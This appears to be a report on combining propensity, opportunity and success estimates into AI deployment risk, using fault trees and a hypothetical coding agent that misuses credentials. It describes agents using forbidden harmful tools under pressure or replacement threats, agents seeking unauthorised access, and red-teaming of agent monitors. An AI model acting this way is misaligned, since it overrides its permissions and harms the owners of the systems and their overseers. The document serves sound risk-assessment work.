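# Combining propensity, opportunity and success estimates into deployment risk

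## What is combined, and why it is measured in parts

The deployment risk of an AI model is the probability, or the expected amount, of a defined harm from using the model in a stated setting over a stated period. The harm can range from a deleted customer database to an attack with mass casualties. It can result from a person misusing the model, or from the model acting as an agent (a system that carries out tasks with little supervision) and taking a damaging step that nobody asked for. Developers estimate deployment risk to decide whether to release a model and with which safeguards. Outside evaluators and regulators estimate it to check the developers' judgment.

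Developers and evaluators almost always measure deployment risk in parts. They test how readily a model would attempt a harmful act, count or guess how often real use would give it the chance, and test whether an attempt would get past the safeguards. Someone then has to combine these results into one judgment, which can be wrong even when the measurements are good.

### Why nobody measures the total directly

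The most obvious obstacle is that serious harm can be rare. If a hypothetical coding agent ran 2,000,000 tasks a year and one in a million ended in serious harm, there would be two such events a year on average, but a trial of 10,000 tasks would have a 99% chance of showing none. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) explains that release tests in general can miss failures even when their queries resemble real ones, because models often receive orders of magnitude more queries in use than in testing. Running more tests helps only up to a point. According to *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), plain repeated sampling takes too much computation to be practical for probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion.

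Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, showed how much a small test can miss. They gave 313 harmful requests to five models with safety training and compared one answer per request with 10,000. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests when sampled once, but 74.0% of them drew at least one harmful response in 10,000 answers. Text answers take little time or compute to produce in bulk, whereas sampling an agent's harmful act hours into a task with real tools takes far more of both.

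Severe harm is also hard to measure because testers cannot let a disaster run its course to count how often it happens. Some of the harms that worry evaluators most have no recorded cases. The EU's AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, and Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, ask what probability can mean for an event such as the use of an AI system to create a bioweapon. An analyst who relies only on observed frequencies may assign a probability of zero to an event that has never happened, while a Bayesian analyst, who starts from a prior estimate and revises it as data come in, assigns a probability above zero. Relying on frequencies also rewards a provider for collecting little data, since a harm that nobody has recorded counts as no risk.

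The parts are easier to measure than the whole. A tester can give the model a mock database a thousand times and count how often it tries to delete the contents. Usage logs show how often the agent has write access to a real one. Testers can also check the safeguards without a model that misbehaves. *Progress Report* (2026), from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, describes how a METR researcher spent weeks inside the developer Anthropic and attacked its agent-monitoring software in place of a model. However, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), an international research agenda, states that tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour.

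Another reason to keep the measurements apart is that a model's abilities are a poor predictor of its behaviour. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) separates capabilities, the tasks a model can complete, from propensities, the behaviours it may exhibit while completing them. *PropensityBench* (2025) compared models' propensity scores with their ratings on LMArena, a widely used measure of general language ability, and found a correlation of only about 0.10 between ability and safety. A general capability score therefore cannot replace a propensity test. The result does not show whether propensity and success are related, because LMArena does not measure skill at evading safeguards.

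### The four quantities

Deployment risk can be split into the same parts as the risk of theft by shop employees. An **opportunity** is an occasion in real use on which the model could attempt the harmful act, like a moment when an employee is alone at an open till. The **exposure rate** is the number of opportunities per task, per user or per year. **Propensity** is the probability that the model attempts the harmful act when it has the opportunity. In the shop, it is the share of those moments in which the employee takes money. **Success probability** is the probability that an attempt produces the harm despite the safeguards in place. In the shop, it is the probability that the stolen money is never recovered, despite the cameras and the nightly count. **Severity** is how bad one harmful event is, in a stated unit such as dollars, hours of outage or lives.

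Knowing only one factor tells us little about the overall risk. A shop can lose nothing to a thoroughly dishonest employee if it never leaves them alone with the cash, but it can lose a good deal to a mostly honest workforce with thousands of unwatched moments a week.

An attempt in this sense need not be intentional. The Open Group's *Risk Taxonomy (O-RT)*, an information-security standard that uses nearly the same factors, gives the example of a technician in a data centre who trips over a power cord. The trip is the attempt, and it succeeds if the plug comes out. An agent that deletes a database because deletion was the quickest way to finish its task has also made an attempt.

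### The basic identity, and when it is exact

The first three quantities combine by multiplication:

expected harmful events = opportunities × P(attempt | opportunity) × P(success | attempt, opportunity)

The upright bar means "given". The second factor is the propensity, and the third is the success probability among attempts made at real opportunities. Suppose the shop's staff have 50,000 moments alone with an open till in a year, take money in 1 of every 1,000, and get away with it 1 time in 5. The expected number of successful thefts that year is 50,000 × 0.001 × 0.2 = 10.

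With those conditions attached, the identity is exact because the fractions cancel. If N is the number of opportunities in the year, A the number of attempts and H the number of successful attempts, then N × (A/N) × (H/A) = H. In a forecast, expected values replace the counts and cancel in the same way. The identity holds even if tills differ or employees do not act independently of one another. It does require that every harmful event comes from an attempt at a counted opportunity, that each opportunity yields at most one attempt and one event, and that each rate describes exactly the cases left by the factor before it.

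Analysts of deliberate misuse apply the same rule. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) defines risk as the annual number of attacks, times the probability that an attack succeeds, times the expected harm per successful attack. The number of attacks already combines opportunity and propensity. The probability of success is the product of the probabilities for each stage of the attack, each conditional on success at all earlier stages. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) has experts estimate the chance of success at each step of a cyberattack given success at the previous step. Conditioning on the previous step is enough because an attacker who has completed it must also have completed all the steps before it.

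The formula is no longer exact when its inputs come from different settings. Suppose cameras cover 40,000 of the shop's 50,000 moments. Employees make 10 of their 50 attempts under a camera, and all 10 fail. They make the other 40 at unwatched tills, where 10 succeed. Overall, 10 of the 50 attempts succeed, so the formula still gives the right answer of 10 thefts. But suppose a security firm measures the success rate by staging thefts at random moments. Four-fifths of its staged thefts happen under a camera and fail, and a quarter of the rest succeed, so the firm reports a success rate of 5%. With that rate, the formula gives 50,000 × 0.001 × 0.05 = 2.5 thefts. Each input is correct for the setting where it was measured, but the result is too low by a factor of four.

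AI evaluators are usually in the security firm's position. Their attempt rates come from staged scenarios, their counts of opportunities from usage logs (often those of an earlier model), and their success rates from exercises in which people, or models under instruction, attack the safeguards. Evaluators who multiply these averages assume that attempts in real use would be about as skilful as the staged ones and would meet the same safeguards. The Open Group explicitly makes a similar assumption, that its risk factors are independent and identically distributed. This is hard to reconcile with another passage of the same standard, which lists the perceived risk of capture among the things that determine whether a thinking attacker acts. If stronger safeguards deter attackers, the attempt rate depends on the safeguards too.

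### Expected events, at least one event, and expected harm

The identity gives the expected number of events, which is the average over many imagined repetitions of the year. It is not a probability and can be larger than one. Calculating the probability of at least one event requires a further assumption, such as that the N opportunities are independent and each has the same small chance q of ending in harm. The probability is then 1 − (1 − q)^N, or very nearly 1 − e^(−λ), where λ is the expected number of events.

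For rare events, the expected number of events and the probability of at least one are almost equal. The FAIR Institute's *Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) Model* (2025) allows an analyst to restate one event in 20 years as a 5% probability in the next 12 months, and the formula gives 4.9%. The approximation becomes inaccurate as the expected number approaches one. In a footnote, Angell and colleagues consider a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output, and set the probability of at least one harmful output approximately equal to the expected number, 1. The correct probability is about 63%, so more than a third of days would have no harmful output. For the coding agent with two expected events a year, the probability of at least one is 86%.

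Even that figure assumes that the harmful events are independent. If the agent instead has a 1% chance of containing a hidden flaw that would cause 200 harmful events in the year, the expected number is still two, but there is a 99% chance that none happen.

The estimated risk also depends on the period and the unit chosen. Gasiola and colleagues point out that the chance of a given interaction causing harm is usually low, while the chance that some interaction causes harm during the year is much higher. A provider free to choose between the two can pick the one that makes its system look safer.

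For a single kind of harm, expected harm is the expected number of events times their average severity. For several kinds, it is the sum of those products, provided they share a unit. Very different risks can have the same expected harm. A thousand incidents a year at $100 each come to $100,000, and so does a 1% chance of a single $10 million loss. Gasiola and colleagues call this the blind spot of expected risk, because an extreme but improbable harm can land in the lowest risk class, and they argue that the AI Act in effect puts severity first. The Open Group warns of the opposite mistake, where an analyst cites only the worst case and ignores its probability. Both warnings are sound, and the simplest way to heed them is to report the number of events and their severity side by side, with the product as an extra.

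### Other names for the same parts

Published assessments divide the problem along similar lines but name the parts differently. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), an assessment of AI agents inside four large developers, sorts its evidence into means, motive and opportunity. Means are the harmful actions the agents could take, motive is whether they might attempt them, and opportunity is whether attempts could succeed, given safeguards. Means and opportunity in this sense are both components of success probability. A reader who mistakes METR's "opportunity" for a count of occasions will leave the exposure rate out of the calculation.

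Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* on Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) divides risk into two parts, which the company assesses separately: the model must attempt the harmful action, and the action must succeed. The update takes as background that the model has the opportunity to perform most of the actions under study, so limited access does not by itself rule any of them out. That is a fair starting point for a model used heavily across a company, but a two-part scheme has no obvious place to record the benefit of giving the model fewer opportunities.

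RAND's *Estimating Terrorism Risk*, an older precedent from security, defines threat as the probability that a specific target is attacked in a specific way during a specified period. This definition combines opportunity and attempt in one number. The report recommends stating risk as expected annual consequences. According to a summary by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has providers examine a model's propensities and affordances as well as its capabilities. Affordances are roughly what a model's tools and access allow it to do, so they affect both opportunity and success.

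| Vocabulary | Chance to act | Attempt | Success | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terms kept here | opportunity, exposure rate | propensity | success probability | severity |
| METR | no separate term | motive | means, "opportunity" | no separate term |
| Anthropic | deployment and usage patterns | alignment assessment | monitoring and security assessment | potential magnitude of impact |
| The Open Group | contact frequency | probability of action | vulnerability | loss magnitude |
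| RAND | part of threat | part of threat | vulnerability | consequences |
| EU Code, per CSET | affordances | propensities | capabilities, affordances | no separate term |

The Open Group's scheme is the closest match, but its terms suit an outside attacker and a company's assets better than a model working on a task. From here on, opportunity means an occasion on which the model could attempt the harm. Success probability covers everything that affects whether an attempt works, including the model's skill and the strength of the safeguards.

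## Defining the harm and drawing a fault tree

An analyst has to define which events count as the harm before counting opportunities or attempts. "The coding agent misuses its access" is too vague, because two people could read the same log and disagree about whether it had happened. Safety engineers write down one precise event, work backwards to the combinations of events that would cause it, and draw the result as a diagram called a fault tree. The analyst first states the harm, the system, the period and the unit of counting, then lists the ways the harm could happen, draws the tree, and marks which of its events have data.

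### Stating the harm

Suppose a software company uses the hypothetical coding agent, which runs 2,000,000 tasks a year, on its own code and servers. The company is worried about credentials, which are the passwords, keys and tokens that let software into a system. It decides that the harm occurs when, during a task, the agent uses a credential it has no authority to use and makes a change to a live system that lasts at least 24 hours. A live system is one that customers depend on, as opposed to a test copy.

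Each part of the definition excludes some events. If the agent wipes a customer database using access the company gave it, the damage may be worse, but that is a different harm and needs its own tree. A change that an engineer reverses after an hour does not count either, though it is worth recording as an incident. The company's written access rules determine whether the agent had authority, regardless of what a user typed in a prompt, because otherwise nobody could settle the question from the logs.

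In a fault tree, the harm is the top event. In *Fault Tree Handbook*, a manual for US nuclear regulators, Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues (1981) warn that a top event that is too general makes the analysis unmanageable, while one that is too specific gives too narrow a view of the system. If the top events are well chosen, a few trees can cover a whole system. Analysts of the Minuteman missile needed only three to cover the whole weapon, for an inadvertent programmed launch, an accidental ignition of the motor and a faulty launch.

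The company also has to decide where the system ends. Vesely and colleagues give the example of a telephone, which could mean the instrument on the desk, the line to the wall or the national network, depending on the complaint. If the bell is too quiet, the system can be just the instrument, but static on the line calls for a much wider boundary. In the agent's case the complaint is a change that lasts a day, so the system has to include the monitoring software and the engineers who would undo the change, as well as the model and its tools. The analyst must also choose how finely to divide the system. If the aim is to estimate a probability, Vesely and colleagues advise dividing it down to the level at which failure data exist.

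### Choosing the unit of counting

A probability means little unless we know what period or how many events it covers. Gasiola and colleagues give the example of a forecast with a 40% chance of rain. This may mean that it rains at some point on 40% of such days, or that the chance is 40% at any given minute, in which case some rain during the day is almost certain. Small harms can add up in a similar way. A single social media post may barely affect a reader's mental health, while a long run of posts has a noticeable effect.

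Suppose the coding agent has a 1 in 10 million chance of causing the harm on each task. If tasks are independent, the same agent has about a 1 in 1,800 chance of causing it per day and an 18% chance per year. Gasiola and colleagues recommend requiring estimates under more than one interpretation, which here would mean reporting both the per-task and per-year chances.

Nuclear regulators faced the same issue. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) estimated the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, or 1 in 200 per year across the 100 reactors expected by about 1980. The study did not extend the calculation to 1,000 reactors in 2000, because reactors built in the meantime would differ from those it had analysed. A developer that replaces the model behind its agent every few months has the same problem within a single year, because the 2,000,000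 tasks are not all run on the same system. A rate measured on the spring model may not hold for the autumn model.

The unit also determines what counts as one event. With a single stolen key, the agent might change 40 servers during one task. The company counts by task, so the number of servers affected belongs under severity. A task is an opportunity if a credential that the agent is not allowed to use comes within its reach at any point. Each opportunity then yields at most one attempt and one harmful event, which is necessary for the multiplication to be exact.

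### Listing the pathways

A pathway is one sequence of events that leads to the harm. Pathways are the core of a threat model, which describes who or what causes a harm, by which steps, and against which safeguards.

In *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, Paté-Cornell (2025) advises grouping scenarios into classes, because further detail would make their number unmanageable and might add no useful information. For example, a key in a configuration file and a key in an error log can share a class if the agent comes across them in the same way. The scenarios should cover human actions and outside events as well as technical failures. Published AI assessments also use short lists, such as the eight pathways in Anthropic's risk reports.

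In *Attack Trees*, Schneier (1999) describes how to find possible attacks on a computer system. The analyst lists every attack that comes to mind, asks someone else to add to the list, and repeats the process, possibly over several months. Schneier concedes that there is always a chance of missing an attack.

Suppose the company finds two ways the coding agent could get a credential. In the first, someone has left a key in a file or log that the agent opens during its task. In the second, a credential store (a service that keeps keys and gives them to programs) has permissions so loose that it would give the agent a key on request.

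### Gates and minimal cut sets

The analyst starts with the harm, which is the top event, and identifies its immediate causes, then the immediate causes of each of those, stopping at events that have data or that nobody can usefully divide. Events are joined by gates. An event above an AND gate occurs only if all the events below it do. For example, a plant loses its on-site power only if both diesel generators and the battery fail. An OR gate needs only one lower event, such as a hardware fault, a human error or a test that leaves a valve closed.

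Vesely and colleagues suggest checking that each input to an OR gate restates the event above it with a more specific cause. "An engineer pasted a key into a log" fails this check as an input to "a credential is within the agent's reach", because the agent must also be able to open that log. The analyst has missed the AND gate that should join these two conditions.

The events in a fault tree need not be malfunctions. In one of the handbook's examples, a drawbridge opens at the wrong moment because its attendant gave the command. The bridge worked properly, but the opening still belongs in the tree. Likewise, a live system that accepts a valid key from the wrong user is working as its designers intended, but that event belongs in the tree too.

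Many events depend on earlier ones, so the handbook includes the condition in the event's definition. The second input to an AND gate becomes "B given A", and its probability is the chance of B when A has already happened. Propensity and success probability are also conditional, so both fit into a fault tree without changing their meaning.

Once the tree is complete, the analyst looks for its minimal cut sets. A cut set is a set of events that together are enough to cause the top event, and it is minimal if removing any one event would make the rest insufficient. The handbook's example is a reactor that receives water from two pumps through one shared valve. A and B are the events that each pump fails, C is the event that the valve closes, "+" means "or", and "·" means "and". The reactor gets no water if C + A·B is true, so the minimal cut sets are {C} and {A, B}.

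A larger tree can hide a structure this simple. The handbook starts from a tree equivalent to

(A + B + C) · (C + A·B)

and multiplies it out. Repeated events collapse, so that C·C is just C and A·A·B is just A·B. Terms such as A·C and B·C are redundant, because C is enough without them. What remains is again C + A·B. Two trees that look different on paper are therefore equivalent if they have the same minimal cut sets.

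We can estimate the probability of the top event by multiplying the probabilities within each cut set and adding the results. Suppose the valve closes with probability 0.001, each pump fails with probability 0.01, and the failures are independent. Both pumps fail with probability 0.0001, so the total is 0.0011. Adding can only overstate the probability, in this case slightly, because it double-counts cases in which more than one cut set occurs. According to Vesely and colleagues, the result is generally within 10% of the true value when the total is below 0.1. Like the expected number of events, the sum becomes a poor approximation of a probability as it approaches one.

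Multiplying the probabilities can instead underestimate the chance that both pumps fail, because a single flood might stop both (a common-cause failure). For this reason, the handbook calls independence an optimal condition.

Cut sets also help analysts decide where to spend effort. The handbook defines a component's importance as the sum of the probabilities of all the cut sets that contain it, divided by the total. In the example, the valve's importance is 91% and each pump's is 9%. Improving the valve would therefore reduce the risk far more than adding a third pump, even though the valve is only a tenth as likely to fail as either pump.

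### Event trees and attack trees

An event tree works forward from one starting event to many possible outcomes, whereas a fault tree works back from one outcome to its many possible causes. At each safeguard, the event tree splits into a branch where the safeguard works and one where it fails. For the coding agent, an event tree could begin with the agent presenting a stolen key, then branch on whether the live system accepts the key, whether an alert reaches an engineer, and whether the engineer undoes the change within a day. The outcomes range from a blocked attempt, through a change that lasts an hour, to the harm as the company defined it. An event tree is therefore the better tool when near misses also do damage.

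The Reactor Safety Study used event trees and fault trees together. It had to estimate the risk because the risk could not be measured directly. About 50 plants of the relevant kind were operating, and none had yet had an accident with a significant release of radioactivity. The study used event trees to trace thousands of possible accident paths, each beginning with an initial failure such as a burst pipe. It then used fault trees to estimate how likely each safety system on those paths was to fail, based on data on pumps, valves, operator errors and maintenance errors. This method made it possible to estimate the probability of failure for a whole system even if that system had never failed.

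A fact sheet from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission describes the study as the first full-scope use of probabilistic risk assessment, which examines both the probability of accidents and their consequences. The method survived the dispute over its first results, since an outside review in 1978 praised it while criticising the study, according to the commission's 2011 history, *The Reactor Safety Study*. The nuclear industry adopted probabilistic assessment after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, according to NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002). NASA had earlier abandoned such calculations after one produced an unacceptably low probability of mission success, and it regained interest only after the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986.

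Unlike equipment, burglars and hackers look for ways around defenses. Schneier's attack trees keep the AND and OR structure of a fault tree but put an attacker's goal at the top. In his example, an attacker can open a safe by picking the lock, cutting it open, learning the combination or arranging for a faulty installation, and there are several ways to learn the combination. The analyst can label each step as possible or impossible, or give it a cost or a probability. The cost of an AND node is the sum of the costs of its steps. The cost of an OR node is that of its cheapest option, because a sensible attacker would choose that one.

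This difference at the OR node affects how much a safeguard helps. In Schneier's tree, the cheapest attack without special equipment is to bribe someone who knows the combination, at $20,000. If the owner raises that person's pay until a bribe would cost $80,000, the attacker switches to threats, and the cost of the attack rises only to $60,000. In a fault tree, by contrast, closing one branch of an OR gate removes that branch's whole share of the risk.

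Which model suits the coding agent depends on how it comes to misbehave. An agent that stumbles on a key while fixing a bug and uses it to finish the job is more like the pump, and clearing keys out of the logs would remove those events. An agent that looks for access, and tries the credential store when it finds nothing in the files, is closer to the burglar. Clearing the logs would then reduce the risk by less than the logs' share of it, because the agent could still get a key another way. Schneier adds that an attack tree is useful only when combined with knowledge of the attackers, including their skill, money and aversion to risk. For an AI agent, that knowledge has to come largely from propensity tests.

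### Adapting the trees to AI

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, by Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), makes two objections to using standard fault trees on AI systems. First, a neural network cannot be divided into components with their own failure rates, whereas engineers can assess a power grid by diagramming its generators, lines and breakers and combining their known failure rates. Second, an AI system can develop ways of failing that its designers did not foresee.

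The first objection applies to the inside of the model much more than to the system around it, because testers can examine credential stores, access rules, alerts and on-call engineers separately. The handbook uses a diamond to mark an event that the analyst leaves undivided for lack of information. "The agent attempts the act" can be such an event, with a measured rate instead of an account of what causes it. The second objection is harder to answer, because a capable agent may find a route to the credential that isn't in the tree.

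Wisakanto and colleagues respond by making the search for hazards more structured. Their framework sorts an AI system's characteristics into capabilities, domain knowledge, affordances and the areas of life where harm could occur. Assessors take one characteristic at a time, imagine it at the highest level plausible for the system, hold the others fixed, and ask what new harms become possible. They consider harms from competence, where the system succeeds at something nobody wanted, separately from harms caused by its mistakes. They then trace the pathways between these characteristics and harms in society, working forwards from the characteristics and backwards from the harms.

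The framework uses coarse bands of likelihood and severity, roughly orders of magnitude, because data on new and rare events are too scarce for exact figures. It also favours breadth over depth, on the principle that "a mediocre answer to the right question" is often worth more than an excellent answer to the wrong one. It is therefore better suited to choosing which harms to draw fault trees for than to estimating the probability of a single harm.

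Much still depends on the assessors. The most specific entries in the hazard list are only illustrations, and assessors must add those that fit their own system. They also choose the bands, guided by reference examples. But the framework requires them to document their assumptions and uncertainties at each step, so that readers who disagree can find the step they dispute.

Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, survey the older tools and give an AI example for each. They argue that scenario building and probability estimation should be done together, and that most work on AI does only one. A list of scenarios cannot support a decision that involves trade-offs unless it comes with estimates. Estimates made without scenarios tend to cover whatever is easy to measure, which in practice has meant scores on capability tests. They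 treat such scores as inputs to a risk model, and suggest using minimal cut sets to decide which events to quantify first.

One of their examples shows why AND and OR gates must be placed carefully. The top event is an AI-enabled disinformation campaign that destabilises an election. It occurs if AI generates convincing fakes AND human oversight fails to detect them, OR AI delivers the material to persuadable voters, OR a platform's algorithms amplify it. Under the usual convention, AND binds more tightly than OR, so targeted delivery alone would be a cut set, even though it requires material to deliver. A more plausible tree would require the fakes, the failure of oversight, and either delivery or amplification. The example is only a sketch in a table, but the two trees would give very different probabilities.

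Touzet and colleagues also summarise Wisakanto and colleagues' formula for likelihood, which multiplies three probabilities: that a capability exists, that someone misuses it if it exists, and that harm follows from the misuse. The formula resembles the identity of opportunities, attempts and successes, but it has no factor for the number of occasions. An assessor who used it for the coding agent would have to fit all 2,000,000 tasks into the probability of misuse, and could easily lose track of whether that probability was per task or per year.

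Touzet and colleagues recommend structured interviews with experts to estimate probabilities that nobody can measure, with the uncertainty stated. They leave the acceptable level of risk to policymakers. The Reactor Safety Study similarly left that judgment to a broader part of society than the people who carried out the study.

### The coding agent's tree

The company can now draw its own tree. The letters on the lowest events are for use in the formulas.

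```
HARM: an unauthorised change to a live system lasts 24 hours
└─ AND
   ├─ A credential the agent may not use is within its reach
   │  └─ OR
   │     ├─ F: the agent opens a file or log that contains one
   │     └─ S: a credential store would give it one on request
   ├─ T: the agent tries to change a live system with it
   ├─ W: the live system carries out the change
   └─ D: nobody reverses the change within 24 hours
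```

Each event is conditional on those above it, so T means "the agent tries, given that a credential is within reach". Multiplying out the OR gate gives

(F + S) · T · W · D = F·T·W·D + S·T·W·D

The tree therefore has two minimal cut sets, one for each route. T, W and D appear in both, so each has an importance of 100%. Halving any one of them would halve the risk if the others stayed the same. Halving F would remove only half of the file route's share of the risk.

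The tree also shows where the measurements go. The number of tasks times the probability of F or S is the number of opportunities in a year. The probability of T is the propensity, and W and D together make up the success probability. The company chose to put the boundary between attempt and success at the moment when the agent presents the credential to a live system. Opening a file that contains a key, or asking the store for one, does not count as an attempt. Testers need to apply the same rule, because if they score the request to the store as an attempt, their attempt rate will be too high for this tree.

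Some tasks will offer both routes, for example in a badly kept project with keys in its logs and loose permissions. Adding the probabilities of F and S counts those tasks twice, which overstates the number of opportunities. The company can avoid this by counting the tasks that offer at least one route.

A single event T is enough only if one attempt rate describes both routes. An agent may often use a key that is already on its screen but rarely request one it should not have. In that case the company should move the OR gate to the top and draw the two pathways in full, with a separate attempt rate for each. A single average rate would give the right number of attempts only if the tests contained the two routes in the same proportion as real use.

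The last step is to mark which events have data. Paté-Cornell distinguishes records of the system itself, surrogate data from similar systems, test results, models and expert opinion. The designers of the first nuclear power plants, for instance, had surrogate data from the reactors in navy submarines. She advises using experts only for the parts of the analysis in which they have real experience. For the coding agent, the marked list might look like this:

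| Event | Factor | Evidence the company could collect | Kind of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| F: key in an open file or log | exposure | scan of the files opened in a sample of tasks | records |
| S: store would release a key | exposure | permission settings of the credential stores | records |
| T: agent tries to use it | propensity | staged tasks with a planted credential | tests |
| W: change goes through | success | engineers attempt the same change under the agent's account | tests |
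| D: change lasts a day | success | drills, and repair times for past faulty changes | tests, surrogate |

The records for F and S describe real tasks, so they need the least interpretation. The repair times for D are more doubtful. Engineers who break something by accident usually know what they did and report it, but a change the agent made with a stolen key may go unreported. Past repair times would then understate the chance of a lasting change. The evidence for T comes from scenarios the testers invented, where the agent may behave differently than in its daily work.

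## Estimating how often a model would attempt the harm

Suppose the company stages 3,000 tasks, each with a planted credential, and the coding agent never presents the credential to a live system. The company now needs a value for T, the propensity in its fault tree. Setting T to zero would make the entire estimated risk zero, which 3,000 tests cannot justify. Evaluators often use a "worst-case propensity" instead, but the phrase can mean three different numbers, and only one of them can be entered directly into the calculation.

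### Three meanings of "worst-case propensity"

"How often a model would attempt the harm" can mean its highest attempt rate under any conditions tested. *PropensityBench* measures how much pressure raises the attempt rate. Each scenario gives an agent a task, a safe tool and a forbidden harmful tool. The safe tool always returns an error, and the agent then receives up to 12 messages of rising pressure, such as a closer deadline, larger financial losses or a threat to replace it. On average, the 12 models tested used the harmful tool in 18.6% of scenarios without pressure and 46.9% with the full sequence of messages. OpenAI's o3 went from 2.2% to 10.5%, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash from 3.7% to 77.8%.

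These rates don't apply to ordinary use, where the safe tool usually works. A scenario counts as a failure if the model uses the harmful tool even once in up to 156 turns. The rates also depend on small choices by the testers, such as what they name the tool. OpenAI's o4-mini used the harmful tool in 15.8% of scenarios when the tool's name sounded dangerous and in 59.3% when it sounded harmless, although the warnings about its consequences were the same.

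The highest measured rate can also be high by chance. If an agent has a true attempt rate of 5% in each of 100 scenarios and testers run each scenario 20 times, there is about an 80% chance that at least one will show a rate of 20% or more.

Other evaluators use the phrase to mean how often a model attempts the harm after they have deliberately searched for inputs that provoke it. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, by Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute, a second model ran the tests and could rewind a conversation to try another approach. Because rewinding creates several branches, the paper reports results separately for the last branch of each conversation, for any branch, and as an average over branches. The any-branch rate can be much higher than the average. If each branch had a 1% chance of an attempt, 100 independent branches would produce at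 least one attempt in 63% of scenarios.

A successful search shows that a behaviour is possible but, as *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out, not how often it occurs. The input may be so unusual that no user would ever send it. An unsuccessful search is also weak evidence, because the testers may have looked in the wrong place.

Finally, a worst-case propensity can be a statistical upper bound, a value that the true rate is unlikely to exceed given the test results and some assumptions. An analyst can use this bound directly in the calculation, as long as they label the result an upper bound too.

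An analyst can include the highest scenario rate in the estimate only after weighting it by how often that scenario occurs in deployment. Suppose the permitted way of doing the task has failed in 2% of real opportunities, and an agent attempts the harm in 20% of those cases. They contribute 0.4 percentage points to its overall propensity. The analyst could also apply the 20% to every opportunity as a stress test, and stop there if the resulting risk was still acceptable. The calculation should exclude the rate from a deliberate search, but the company can use the inputs found in that search to decide which conditions to look for in its logs.

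### How to read zero attempts

If the true attempt rate is p and the n tests are independent, the probability of seeing no attempts is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

For small p, (1 − p)^n is very close to e^(−np). Taking logarithms gives np = ln 20, which is 2.996, so

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For the coding agent, the 95% upper bound is 3/3,000, or 0.1%. If the true rate were higher, a test of this size would have shown at least one attempt more than 95% of the time. A 99% bound replaces 3 with ln 100, or about 4.6, and gives 0.15%. One observed attempt would raise the 95% bound to about 0.16%.

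In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) write that "zero is not a rate". They trained a small model to compare secret tokens securely, and 2,000 runs typically showed no failures before or after the training. Those runs gave an upper limit on each version's failure rate, but it took a few hundred thousand runs to show that the training had helped.

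A Bayesian estimate needs a prior for the attempt rate. With a uniform prior, which treats all rates from 0 to 100% as equally plausible, zero attempts in n tests give an average estimate of 1/(n + 2). Another common choice, the Jeffreys prior, gives more weight to rates near 0 and 100%, and its average is (k + ½)/(n + 1) for k attempts. The results for zero attempts in 3,000 tests are:

| Method | Average estimate | 95% upper bound |
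|---|---|---|
| Rule of three | none | 0.10% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 0.033% | 0.10% |
| Bayesian, Jeffreys prior | 0.017% | 0.064% |

The first two bounds agree but mean different things. The rule of three is based on how often such a test would miss a higher rate. The Bayesian bound means that, given the prior, the rate has a 95% chance of being lower. For every 10,000 opportunities, the company could enter 10 attempts as an upper bound, or about 3 or 2 as an average. It should not mix the two, for example by calling the 10 an expected number.

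All these figures assume 3,000 independent tests. If the company wrote 100 scenarios and ran 30 slight variations of each, and the agent tends to do the same thing in every variation, the company has learned little more than it would from 100 tests. The bound is then closer to 3%.

They also assume that the company notices every attempt. If its reviewers catch only 80% of attempts, the bound rises to 0.125%. Graders can also raise false alarms. In the study by Souly and colleagues, an automated grader flagged a small share of conversations as sabotage, but people who reviewed a sample of the flagged conversations judged that none of them were.

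### Do the tests resemble real use?

The bound applies only to the kinds of tasks from which the company drew its tests. Suppose the agent in the earlier example makes an attempt in 20% of opportunities where the permitted route has failed, and never otherwise. The route fails in 2% of real opportunities, so the agent's true propensity is 0.4%. If the route works in all 3,000 tests, the company will see no attempts and report a bound of 0.1%, a quarter of the true rate. Another 30,000 tests of the same kind would worsen the error by lowering the reported bound to about 0.01%. If the company instead drew 3,000 tests at random from real opportunities, it would expect 12 attempts and have about a 6 in a million chance of seeing none.

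One solution is to build the tests from past use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) did this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They sampled real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, removed everything after a chosen user message, and had the new model write the next reply. They used the share of replies with a given misbehaviour to forecast the new model's rate, then compared the forecast with the actual rate after release.

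Across three releases and 20 categories of misbehaviour, forecast and actual rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But in the largest miss for GPT-5.4, the forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 and the actual rate was 35.2. On average, the forecasts were no better than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. They were more useful where behaviour had changed, beating the no-change assumption in eight of the 11 categories whose rates had moved by a factor of at least 1.5.

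Agents are harder to test this way, because their tasks depend on files and services that have since changed, and letting an untested model act on live systems could cause the harm under study. Williams and colleagues had another model simulate the tools, using a copy of the code from the time, records of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. When a third model had to tell the real run from the simulated one, it picked the simulated one 49.5% of the time, about what guessing would give. The coding agent's company could replay past tasks in which the agent could reach a credential, but this would miss situations that arise only because the new model has new tools or users.

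### Separating the tendency from the test

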